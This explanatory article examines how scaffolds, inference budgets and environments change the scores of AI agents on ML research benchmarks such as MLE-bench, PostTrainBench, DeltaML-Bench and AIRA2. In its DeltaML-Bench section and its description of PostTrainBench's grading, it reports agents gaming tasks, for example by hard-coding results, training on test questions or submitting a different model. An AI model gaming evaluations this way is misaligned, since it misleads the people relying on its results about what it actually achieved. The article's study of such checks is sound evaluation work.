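# How scaffolds, prompting and inference budgets change measured AI research capability

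## What does a score on an ML research test measure?

Tests of machine learning (ML) research ability give an AI system a task from the work of ML researchers and engineers, such as training a model on a new dataset or reproducing a published paper, and grade its output. The results matter because AI that can do this work could speed up further AI development. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) notes that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all treat automated AI research as a capability to track.

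People usually attach the score to the name of a model, but the system tested was an AI agent. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, defines an AI agent as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools.

A language model uses its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, to turn a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a probability for each possible next token. It cannot open a file or start a training run by itself. The scaffold is the program around the model that prompts it, runs its tool calls, keeps its memory and decides what happens next. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the scaffold shows the model the current context, picks out any tool calls in the reply, executes them, appends the results and repeats. A trajectory is one complete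 run of an agent on one task.

### One trajectory, from instructions to grade

Rank and colleagues give a condensed trajectory as an example, in which an agent had to do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The agent was Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, a scaffold also made by Anthropic. It was told to improve the performance of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model without post-training, on HumanEval. In that test, a model completes Python functions. The agent had ten hours on one H100 (a data-centre GPU) and an internet connection, but no starter code or training data.

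In its first eleven turns the agent wrote a seven-item task list, checked the clock and tried Gemma on 20 problems. Gemma solved none. The agent then searched the web for a dataset of coding exercises and wrote a training script, with a filter to drop any example that defined a function from HumanEval. Its first training run, two passes over 203,178 examples, was far too long. The command timed out after nearly five hours and 43 minutes, with 38% of the run done.

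With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and a single pass, and this time training finished. The evaluation then crashed because a configuration file was missing. The agent identified and downloaded the file, and Gemma scored 28.7% on 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained Gemma once more, on 30,000 examples. Gemma scored 37.3%, and the agent copied the result into the submission folder. The whole run took 104 turns over nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

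After the agent stops, the test's own program runs the submitted model on the benchmark. Another language model checks for cheating, such as training on test questions or submitting a different model. If it finds any, the run receives the score of the untrained model.

Even then, the result fills only one cell in a grid of 28, since PostTrainBench pairs four small models with seven benchmarks. Rank and colleagues average over the four models and then weight each benchmark by

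1 / (score of the official post-trained models − score of the untrained models).

Competition mathematics, where official post-training adds 27.5 points, therefore counts about three times as much as function calling, where it adds 83.5.

The 37.3% partly reflects what Claude Opus 4.5 knows about training models and partly reflects the test conditions. The abandoned run needed almost fifteen hours in all, so a longer time limit would have allowed it to finish. Without internet access, the agent could not have downloaded a dataset.

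### The four arguments of a score

A compact way to keep track of this is to write the score as a function with four arguments:

S(model, scaffold, budget, environment).

The model is a particular set of weights, which a product name does not always identify. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from a network of government evaluators, warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the weights at lower precision.

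The scaffold covers the prompts, the loop, memory handling and the stopping rule. Changing it can multiply a score even if everything else stays the same. The boundary between scaffold and environment has to be set by convention, and here a web-search tool counts as part of the scaffold, while the machine's internet access counts as part of the environment.

The budget is whatever the evaluator limits, typically tokens, hours or attempts. It also includes reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before each answer or action. Budgets that look alike can count different things. PostTrainBench's ten-hour limit includes the time a model spends thinking. TasteVal's 40-hour compute budget counts only the time the GPU is busy, so thinking doesn't use it up, although it does count toward a separate 120-hour limit on elapsed time.

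The environment is everything else the agent encounters: the task, the data, the hardware, the feedback it gets along the way and the grader at the end. The grader deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because the measured rate of progress can depend on it. Jaffe and Sherburn graded one set of runs in two ways. The best models' scores have doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 when the grade is based on how little computing a model needs to match a human expert. When the grade is based on the quality of the final result, scores have doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

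A model's score can change even when its weights do not, because the weights fix only how the model responds to a given text. The scaffold and environment determine which text it receives, and the budget determines how often. These effects build up over a long run. If a scaffold shortens a log and cuts the line with the error message, the model may spend its next twenty turns repairing the wrong thing. PostTrainBench gives a small-scale example of scores changing without training. The untrained models that agents start from average 7.5% when the grader's prompt contains no examples, and 18.1% when it includes a few worked examples and drops the chat format.

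Two runs with all four arguments equal will also differ, because models choose their tokens partly at random. So S is best read as an average,

S(m, s, b, e) = E[g(τ)],

where m, s, b and e stand for the four arguments, τ is a trajectory that this set-up might produce and g(τ) is its grade. Evaluators estimate the average from several seeds, meaning independent repeats of the same run. Sometimes the spread is enormous. Over three repeats with Claude Opus 4.6, PostTrainBench's result for school arithmetic averaged 41.0% with a standard deviation of 19.3 points.

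### The tests that recur

MLE-bench, by Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. An agent normally gets 24 hours per competition. The main score is the medal rate, the share of competitions in which the agent's result would have earned at least a bronze medal against the human entrants. A bronze requires finishing in the top 40% of a small field, or the top 10% of one with at least a thousand teams. The best agent in the original paper reached 16.9%. By February 2026, OpenAI's leaderboard for the test listed an agent at 61.3%, and the two entries above it were flagged for known leakage of test answers.

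RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, compares agents with human experts on seven open-ended research engineering tasks. It scores them on a continuous scale where the agent's starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1, so an agent that beats the reference solution scores above 1.

In PaperBench, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), an agent must replicate one of 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference, writing all the code from scratch without looking at the original authors' code. The graders rerun the agent's code on a fresh machine, and a language model marks it against a tree of pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 across the 20 papers. The replication score is the weighted share of requirements that the submission meets. Because this gives partial credit, the best average score in the PaperBench paper, 21.0%, does not mean that the agent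 replicated a fifth of the papers.

The trajectory above comes from PostTrainBench. An agent's score is the weighted average performance of the models it post-trains, each within ten hours on one GPU. The best agent in the March 2026 paper scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official post-trained versions. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

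TasteVal separates experiment design from coding. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results on eight research tasks, while a second agent, the same for every participant, writes and runs the code. The main score is a compute multiplier. A model scores 2 if it needs 20 GPU hours to match what the best human expert reached in 40. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn add that the multiplier holds only relative to the tasks, the compute budget, the fixed coding agent and the skill of their human experts.

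These scales have so little in common that a 20% on one can't be compared with a 20% on another. The tests also cover only part of research. Chan and colleagues point out that a Kaggle competition comes with a clear problem statement, clean data and a metric, whereas in real AI research, finding the data and the metric is often part of the problem.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists prompts that encourage planning, access to tools such as a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, agent scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticise one another. All of these leave the weights unchanged and change other arguments of S.

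Fine-tuning, a further round of training, is an exception because it produces new weights. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, still includes it in its example guidelines for elicitation because people who steal a model, download it or work at the company that made it could also fine-tune it.

What a model could do under better elicitation than a given test used is its latent capability. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the score that the same model would reach under a stated, stronger level of elicitation:

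gap = S(model, stronger set-up) − S(model, set-up of the test).

The gap has to be measured against a stated reference. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance. Nobody can therefore compute a gap relative to the best conceivable elicitation.

In an invented example, two teams test the same model on the same twenty ML tasks. Team A runs it in a bare loop with a limit of two hours per task. The model completes six tasks, and Team A publishes a score of 30%. Team B first spends a month improving a scaffold on separate practice tasks, then allows 24 hours per task. The model completes eleven, and Team B publishes 55%. Both teams have correctly measured S, but at different points, so neither figure is the model's one real score. Relative to Team B's set-up, the elicitation gap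 in Team A's score is 25 points. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a claim about capability that leaves out such details of elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration.

### Comparing models and bounding them

Team A may have wanted to know which of several models to buy, while Team B may have worried about what the model could do in the hands of a well-funded group. Comparing models requires a different amount of elicitation than estimating the upper limit of what one model could do.

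To compare models, an evaluator changes only the model and keeps the scaffold, budget and environment equal. Elicitation has to be good enough that no model fails for a trivial reason, but it doesn't need to get the best possible performance from each one. Deciding what counts as equal is hard. The International Network's guide says that grading should always be the same for every model, but it is less strict about prompts, because a model's score on a prompt that suits it badly is little evidence of what it could do. Rank and colleagues ran many of their models in the makers' own scaffolds, so their leaderboard ranks pairs of model and scaffold. Jaffe and Sherburn gave humans and models the same GPU hours, yet an average run cost $9,123 with a human expert and $282 with Claude Opus 5.5.

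A ranking also holds only for the conditions that produced it. Suppose a rival model completes seven of the twenty tasks under Team A's conditions and nine under Team B's. It beats the original model in Team A's test, seven to six, but loses in Team B's, nine to eleven. Test conditions also affect comparisons in practice, at least outside ML research. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity, and found that newer models usually pull ahead at large budgets, which a test with one small budget can miss. The paper recommends reporting scores as curves over budget.

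Bounding a model means estimating how much it could do if someone tried hard to get the most out of it. A genuine success shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails with one set-up might succeed with another, so a measured score is a lower bound on what the model can do. This holds only if the successes are genuine. For example, OpenAI's list of known faults in MLE-bench includes a competition about requests for free pizza in which one data field gives away the answer.

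*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is optimal. This seems correct for an absolute ceiling, but developers usually want a weaker bound, on what a particular kind of actor could achieve with a particular amount of effort. Google DeepMind's document uses the amount of effort a motivated bad actor would put in. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to fix trivial failures, such as agent code that cuts off the task instructions, and then to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Such a bound is useful, but it depends on a guess about what other people will try. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and Google DeepMind's document does not specify how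 much effort is enough.

A test that compares models fairly can therefore still underestimate what they can do. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a shared set-up may hold back every model in it. For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models under nearly uniform conditions, which suits a trend line, but they acknowledge that they put only limited effort into elicitation. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 may well be too low as an estimate of the most the model could do on those tasks.

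## How much does the scaffold change the score of the same model?

The effect of changing the scaffold is the difference in score when the model, budget and environment stay the same. In 2024, Chan and colleagues measured it on MLE-bench by running OpenAI's GPT-4o in three open-source scaffolds. On their leaderboard, GPT-4o has medals in 8.6% of competitions with AIDE, 4.9% with OpenHands and 1.6% with MLAB. The original paper reported 8.7%, 4.4% and 0.8%, respectively.

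AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle competitions, searches through candidate programs and repeatedly prompts the model to improve them until the 24 hours are up or it reaches a cap on the number of candidates. OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose scaffolds that give the model a set of tools and let it choose what to do next, including when to stop.

In these two scaffolds, GPT-4o often stopped far too soon, sometimes within minutes, although it was told to keep improving for the full 24 hours. In MLAB it also often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. These problems persisted even after Chan and colleagues fixed the most obvious faults in each scaffold and reworded MLAB's "Final Answer" tool to discourage early finishes.

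The scaffolds differed more in how often a valid submission won a medal than in how often GPT-4o made a valid submission. It made one in 55% of attempts with AIDE, 52% with OpenHands and 44% with MLAB. About one valid submission in six earned a medal with AIDE, compared with one in twelve with OpenHands and one in 55 with MLAB. A first working solution rarely wins a medal, and AIDE was the only one of the three that forced the model to keep working after it had one.

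Replacing MLAB with AIDE raised GPT-4o's score by 7.9 points. This is nearly as much as the 8.2 points gained within AIDE by replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview, the strongest model in the paper.

### Two models in three scaffolds

GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger one might need less help. In *MARS*, Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested two newer Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, on all 75 MLE-bench competitions. They ran the models in AIDE, AIRA-dojo (another open-source search scaffold) and their own scaffold, MARS. Every agent had 24 hours per competition on the same kind of machine, with one A100 GPU. The table gives medal rates in percent, with the standard error over three runs.

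| Scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1 ± 0.4 | 32.4 ± 2.5 | 9.3 |
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4 ± 1.2 | 37.8 ± 2.5 | 13.4 |
| MARS | 43.1 ± 1.6 | 56.0 ± 1.5 | 12.9 |
| MARS minus AIDE | 20.0 | 23.6 | |

The newer model scores 11.9 points higher than the older one, averaged over the three scaffolds, and MARS scores 21.8 points higher than AIDE, averaged over the two models. The scaffold effect is nearly twice the model effect in this grid, but almost all of it comes from MARS. AIDE and AIRA-dojo differ by only 1.3 points with the older model and 5.4 with the newer one. Neither gap is clearly larger than chance, so someone who compared only those two scaffolds would conclude that the scaffold hardly matters.

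The interaction is the amount by which the scaffold effect depends on the model. For MARS and AIDE it is

(56.0 − 32.4) − (43.1 − 23.1) = 3.6 points,

with a standard error of about 3.3. To a good approximation, then, the two effects simply add up. The total may hide some variation by difficulty, however. On the 22 easiest competitions, MARS's lead over AIDE shrinks from 31.8 points with the older model to 21.2 with the newer one. On the 38 of medium difficulty it grows from 14.9 to 26.3. Perhaps Gemini 3 Pro can win the easy medals in any scaffold, while the medium ones only come within reach when a strong model also has a good scaffold. Three runs are too few to be confident of this.

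The grid also shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher in MARS than Gemini 3 Pro does in either of the other scaffolds. A reader who saw 43.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 32.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, without the scaffold names, would wrongly conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the stronger model.

Under the same limits, the 24-hour version of MARS cost $60.50 and AIRA-dojo cost $39.00. Extra spending can't fully explain MARS's higher score, because a four-hour version reached 28.4% for $9.60, compared with AIRA-dojo's 24.4%. A more serious reservation is that Chen and colleagues built MARS themselves, so they probably knew much better how to get good results from it than from its rivals.

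### A scaffold that helps one model and not the other

A scaffold's effect on the score can depend on the model. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) gave agents 48 tasks from published ML papers. For each task, the agent received the paper, its code and its dataset, and had to beat the published result. They compared Modular, a general tool-using scaffold adapted from one by METR, with their own ARG scaffold, which explores a tree of solutions and analyses its failures. Each combination of model and scaffold got four six-hour runs per task and, in a separate setting, two twelve-hour runs. The success rate is the percentage of runs that beat the published result.

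| Model and setting | Modular | ARG | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 6 hours | 9.4 | 33.9 | +24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 6 hours | 24.5 | 30.2 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5, 12 hours | 15.6 | 49.0 | +33.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 12 hours | 22.9 | 19.8 | −3.1 |

ARG more than tripled GPT-5's success rate in both settings. It helped Claude slightly in the six-hour runs and seems to have hurt it in the twelve-hour runs. In the six-hour runs, Claude is well ahead of GPT-5 in Modular but slightly behind it in ARG. The interaction between model and scaffold there is 18.8 points, far larger than in the MARS grid.

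The size of the improvements points the same way. Moukpe and colleagues calculate

improvement = 100 × (agent's result − published result) / published result,

with the sign reversed for metrics where lower is better, and count a failure as zero. In the six-hour setting, GPT-5's mean improvement was 2.6% with Modular and 10.3% with ARG, while Claude's went from 3.2% to 6.2%. Claude's mean improvement rose in the twelve-hour setting too, from 1.8% to 5.4%, even though its success rate fell. These means say little about a typical task. Across the different configurations, the five best tasks supplied between 58% and 98% of all the improvement, and in six of the eight configurations the median task showed none.

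In the six-hour setting, GPT-5 scored higher with ARG than with Modular while using slightly fewer tokens per run, 10.3 million against 11.2 million. Claude used eight times as many tokens with ARG as with Modular, 9.0 million against 1.1 million, but gained little. In the twelve-hour setting, Claude's ARG runs ended after 0.8 hours on average, and it isn't clear why they stopped so early.

Some of ARG's advantage may come from fewer runs being disqualified for cheating rather than from better research, because a violation can reduce a score to zero. The benchmark's checks flagged 33.3% of Claude's six-hour Modular runs and 10.9% of GPT-5's for gaming the task, for example by hard-coding a result, but flagged no ARG runs. Moukpe and colleagues did not test which part of ARG made the difference, and they too were testing their own scaffold.

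### The same small models in several scaffolds

The scaffold can also change which of two smaller models scores higher. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies a training method, but it also reports scores for Alibaba's Qwen3 models without that training. On the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions, the 14-billion-parameter model won medals more often than the 30-billion-parameter model with ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting (18.2% against 13.6%), and with AIDE (27.3% against 13.6%), but less often with AIRA (9.1% against 18.2%).

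There are 22 competitions, so each medal adds about 4.5 percentage points to a score. The 14-billion-parameter model's three scores correspond to four, six and two medals, and the larger model's to three, three and four. Zhou and colleagues give no error bars, and a couple of lucky runs could produce this pattern.

Their results on MLE-Dojo, a set of 62 other Kaggle-based tasks, are harder to dismiss. MLE-Dojo scores agents by their standing relative to human competitors. In its own scaffold, MLE-Agent, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 9.6 and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 29.1. In AIDE, the smaller model scored higher, at 37.7 compared with 26.0 for the larger.

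The smaller model seems to have struggled in MLE-Agent mostly because it often failed to make a valid submission. It made one on only 27% of tasks, compared with 74% in AIDE. The larger model made one on 71% of tasks in MLE-Agent and 60% in AIDE. A low score in one scaffold may therefore reflect difficulty with that scaffold's format or workflow more than a lack of knowledge about machine learning.

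### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

In the MARS grid, the score gap between MARS and AIDE was no smaller for the newer Gemini model, so these results don't support the idea that good models need only a reasonable scaffold.

The most direct test comes from outside ML research. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Jason Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One preregistered prediction, that the strongest models would vary least, did not hold. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between scaffolds, more than that of the smaller Claude models, while GPT-5.5's varied by only 6.

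The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault at the provider. Counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so the gap is not due only to how the scaffolds organise the work. Even so, there is little reason to assume the scaffold effect will disappear as models improve.

### Whether model rankings survive

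*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) is the usual source for the view that rankings stay stable even when scores change. The study covers 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight agent benchmarks, mostly outside ML research. Ndzomga tested whether a benchmark could use fewer tasks by choosing a subset without one scaffold's results, then using it to predict how agents in that scaffold would do on the whole benchmark.

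The predictions ranked the agents well, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 means an identical order) and about nine in ten pairs of agents in the right order. They were much less accurate for the scores themselves, with an R² of 0.65 (1 would be perfect). These figures use whichever method of choosing tasks worked best on each benchmark.

The study shows that results on a few well-chosen tasks can predict results on many, but it does not show that models keep their order when the scaffold changes. Each "agent" is a pair of model and scaffold, and the prediction for an agent uses that agent's own results on the smaller set of tasks. If GPT-5 fell behind Claude in a new scaffold, a good subset would correctly show it behind, and the correlation would stay high. Seven of the eight benchmarks also had only two scaffolds each.

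Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tackle the question of model order directly. They split the variation in results into parts due to models, scaffolds, tasks and their combinations, and define "inter-scaffold reliability", which is high when two scaffolds put the same models in the same order. With a very large number of tasks, their formula reduces to

reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA).

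Here σ²_M is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, and σ²_MA is the variance from particular models suiting particular scaffolds. The average strength of a scaffold does not appear, because a scaffold that raises every model equally leaves their order unchanged. This is roughly what happened in the MARS grid, where Gemini 3 Pro led in all three scaffolds. The order did change in DeltaML-Bench's six-hour setting, where Claude led by 5.7 points on average but its lead differed by 18.8 points between the two scaffolds.

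Hardy and colleagues' estimates range from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research by running its code. The higher estimate is encouraging because CORE-Bench Hard is much closer to ML research. But both estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% intervals are 0.004 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard.

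The reliability of model rankings also depends on which models are in the pool. If some are very strong and others very weak, almost any scaffold will separate them, so high reliability is weak evidence that different scaffolds would rank two similarly strong models the same way. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10, because the uncertainty comes largely from having tried so few scaffolds.

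For ML research, a ranking from a single scaffold is reasonable evidence of which model is better when the models' scores are far apart. When the scores are close, as they were for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in ARG, the ranking mostly reflects the particular combinations of model and scaffold tested.

### Hardware, run time and chance

Some of these comparisons varied more than just the scaffold. In the 2024 experiment, all agents had the same type of machine and 24 hours, but Chan and colleagues limited OpenHands to 100 GiB of the machine's 440 GB of memory for technical reasons. It is hard to say whether this limit reduced the number of medals OpenHands won.

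Chen and colleagues also report 62.7% for MARS+, which runs two searches at once. MARS+ had two H100 GPUs and four times as many processor cores as ordinary MARS, so its 6.7-point lead can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. DeltaML-Bench gives both scaffolds the same limits within each setting, but moving from six to twelve hours also halves the number of attempts.

Leaderboard comparisons are even less controlled. On the MLE-bench leaderboard, the first version of the MLE-STAR-Pro scaffold scores 38.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the next version scores 44.0% with the same model. The first version ran for 12 hours and the second for 24, so the difference can't be attributed to the new version alone.

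The largest scaffold effects are well beyond the variation between seeds. MARS's lead over AIDE is about twelve standard errors with Gemini 2.5 Pro and eight with Gemini 3 Pro. In 2024, AIDE's lead over MLAB was about eleven standard errors, and its lead over OpenHands was just under three. For DeltaML-Bench, Moukpe and colleagues give intervals that cover variation between tasks but not between seeds. However, GPT-5's six-hour success rates correspond to 18 successes out of 192 runs with Modular and 65 out of 192 with ARG, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's apparent loss in the twelve-hour setting is 19 successes instead of 22, out of 96 runs, so the change of sign may be due to chance.

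Evidence from software engineering is similar. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines the leaderboard of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix faults in real programs. For models that appear with several scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scores is 15.6 points. When the same scaffold and model appear more than once, the median gap is 5.4 points, though some of that may come from updates to the scaffold between submissions.

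The scaffold's effect is much less clear in small tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one model's success rate on 15 customer-service tasks varied by up to 27 points between scaffolds, but noise from single trials alone was about 13 points.

Chan and colleagues recommend at least three seeds for MLE-bench, which is enough to detect a 20-point gap but often too few to detect a 5-point one. Chen and colleagues ran each scaffold three times with Gemini 3 Pro, and AIRA-dojo's 5.4-point lead over AIDE was only about 1.5 standard errors. If the variation between runs stayed the same, a lead of that size would need about six runs of each scaffold to reach two standard errors.

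## Which parts of a scaffold raise the score?

To find out why one scaffold scores higher than another, researchers change one part at a time. Many of these experiments start from AIDE, which has a simple algorithm. *MLE-World* (2026) describes AIDE as the base of most later agents for ML engineering.

### How AIDE searches

*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) treats ML engineering as a search for the program with the highest score, usually a validation score that the program computes on a held-out part of the training data. AIDE keeps every program it has tried as a node in a tree, linked to the program it was derived from.

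Three operators, the scaffold steps that make or change a candidate solution, create new nodes. Draft prompts the model for a short plan and a complete new program. Debug gives the model a broken program with its error messages and prompts it for a repair that keeps the approach. Improve prompts the model to make exactly one change to a working program, such as using a different optimiser, so that the change's effect on the score can be measured.

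AIDE chooses each operator by a fixed rule instead of leaving the choice to the model. It first drafts a few programs, then debugs broken ones, and otherwise improves the working program with the best validation score, which makes the search greedy. *ConflictGuide* (2026), a later study that runs AIDE, sets the debugging probability to 0.5 and limits chains of repairs to a depth of three. The prompt contains only a summary of earlier attempts, so a long run doesn't fill the context window. When time is up, AIDE submits the program with the best validation score.

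This invented run has three drafts, and the task is to recognise plant diseases from photographs of leaves. The scores are accuracies, and AIDE has no access to the last column.

| Node | Operator | Parent | Program | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft | none | Small image network, trained from scratch | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Draft | none | Large pre-trained network | crashed | none |
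| 3 | Draft | none | Decision trees on colour statistics | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Debug | 2 | Same network, image size corrected | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 5 | Improve | 4 | Adds flipped and cropped photographs | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 6 | Improve | 5 | Lowers the learning rate | 0.91 | 0.90 |

If the run ends here, AIDE submits node 5, although node 6 would have done better on the test. If the run continues, AIDE tries another change to node 5. It doesn't return to node 1 while node 5 has the highest score, even if two further changes would have made node 1 the best program.

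### Operators and search policies

A natural remedy is a search policy (the rule for choosing which candidate to work on next) that sometimes returns to neglected branches. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) tested whether this helps by separating AIDE's operators from its greedy policy and varying each.

One alternative policy was Monte Carlo tree search. Starting at the root of the tree, it repeatedly moves to the child v of the current node u with the highest value of

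Q(v) + c · √(ln N(u) / (N(v) + ε)),

where Q(v) is the average validation score in the branch below v, N counts visits, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The second term is a bonus for rarely visited branches. With c = 0.25 and six visits to the parent, it adds 0.33 to a branch with one visit and 0.17 to a branch with four. The other alternative was evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs, favours the better ones as parents and sometimes combines two of them.

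Neither policy meaningfully improved results with AIDE's operators. In the Monte Carlo search, changing c from 0 (no bonus) to 0.75 made a marginal difference. Removing AIDE's memory of earlier attempts also had almost no effect on the medal rate.

Toledo and colleagues then wrote new operators, called AIRA. The prompts call for simple ideas first and more complex ones later. When the model drafts or improves a solution, it gets only the other attempts made from the same starting point, which should lead it to try something different. When it debugs, it gets the whole chain of earlier repairs, so that it doesn't undo and redo the same fix. The prompts also encourage reasoning models to think at length, and the AIRA operators produced about twice as many tokens.

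On the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions, AIDE had a medal rate of 39.8% with DeepSeek-R1 and 20 seeds. Switching to the AIRA operators while keeping the greedy search policy raised the rate by 5.7 points, to 45.5%. Then replacing the greedy policy with Monte Carlo search added 1.5 points, for a rate of 47.0%. With OpenAI's o3, the two policies performed about the same.

The 5.7 points are the combined effect of all the changes to the operators, including the extra thinking. A larger difference, 10.7 points, appeared with no change to the algorithm. When Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE with o1-preview in their own computing environment, it won medals in 45.9% of attempts, compared with the 35.2% that Chan and colleagues had reported for the same competitions.

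### The gap between validation and test scores

In the invented run, node 5 scored higher than node 6 on validation data but lower on the test. This happens often because a validation score is a noisy estimate of the test score, so the highest of many validation scores is likely to be inflated by luck.

Toledo and colleagues tested how much lacking the test scores lowers agents' medal rate by letting agents use those scores, which a real competitor never has. When test scores guided both the search and the final choice, the medal rate rose by 9.4 points for Monte Carlo search, 12.4 for evolutionary search, 15.0 for greedy search with the AIRA operators, and 16.6 for greedy search with AIDE's operators.

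Most of the loss came from choosing which program to submit. When the search used validation scores as usual but the final program was chosen by test score, medal rates rose by 9 to 11.6 points. This recovered all of the loss for the Monte Carlo and evolutionary agents and more than 60% of it for the greedy ones. The agents had often written a program good enough for a medal and then submitted a different one. Choosing perfectly among finished programs would have raised their medal rates more than switching from AIDE's operators to AIRA's did.

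Over the 24 hours, AIDE's medal rate kept rising when measured by its own validation scores, while its true medal rate levelled off and fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting, meaning the search had adapted its programs to quirks of the validation data.

### What each change in AIRA2 was worth

Several of the same researchers later challenged that explanation in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They suspected that the problem was how agents graded themselves. In AIDE and the first AIRA, each program chooses its own validation split and reports its own score. One program may get an easy split, and another may have a bug that produces a perfect score. A greedy search then keeps building on the buggy program.

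AIRA2 takes the grading away from the agent. Before the search begins, the scaffold splits the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. Every candidate gets the same split. A separate container computes the scores, and the agent never sees the labels in the two 10% parts.

There are two other major changes. Eight workers, each with its own GPU, run experiments in parallel without waiting for one another. The model also works as a small agent that can inspect the data, run trial experiments and fix errors before it submits a program, rather than responding once to a fixed prompt to draft, debug or improve one.

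An evolutionary search coordinates the workers. It picks each parent from N candidates with probability proportional to (N − r + 1)^(1/T), where r is the candidate's rank (1 for the best). Hambardzumyan and colleagues set T to 0.2, which makes the exponent 5. Among 20 candidates, the best then has about a 26% chance of being picked, so the search favours the best candidate but still often picks others.

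An ablation study tested AIRA2 on 30 MLE-bench competitions with Gemini 3 Pro and three seeds, and then removed one component at a time. The main measure was percentile rank, the share of human competitors the agent would have beaten. These are the results after 24 hours.

| Version | Percentile rank | Change | Medal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AIRA2, eight GPUs | 71.8 | | 57.8 |
| Four GPUs | 71.2 | −0.6 | 55.6 |
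| Fixed prompts in place of small agents | 68.6 | −3.2 | 52.2 |
| No evolution | 64.0 | −7.8 | 45.9 |
| Agents grade themselves | 56.8 | −15.0 | 46.5 |
| One GPU | 56.8 | −15.0 | 41.1 |

Each percentile rank has a standard error of about four points. Much of this error seems to come from differences between competitions, which all versions share, so the comparisons are probably more precise than the errors suggest, but a difference of 3.2 points is still weak evidence. Hambardzumyan and colleagues put the value of the new grading at 13.0 points in their text, but their table implies 15.0. The losses can't be added up, because the components depend on one another. For example, without evolution, eight GPUs only produce unrelated attempts, and after 72 hours this version scored 65.2, barely more than the 63.5 of a single GPU with evolution.

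The new grading also supports their explanation of the gap. If AIRA2 had been overfitting to the data that guided its search, choosing the final program on that data should have worked much worse than choosing it on the untouched 10%. But the difference was marginal, and test performance kept improving. The earlier decline therefore seems to have come mostly from inconsistent grading, at least over runs of this length.

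AIRA2 complicates the finding that operators matter more than search. Its evolutionary search raises the score more than the switch to small agents, whose advantage shrinks from 5.5 points after three hours to 2.3 after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that noisy scores distorted the earlier comparison of search policies. This makes sense, because search can't help much when the scores don't reliably show which programs are good. But their version without evolution starts every program from scratch, which is a far more drastic change than replacing greedy search with Monte Carlo search. The comparison therefore shows that building on earlier programs helps, but not how much the rule for choosing them matters.

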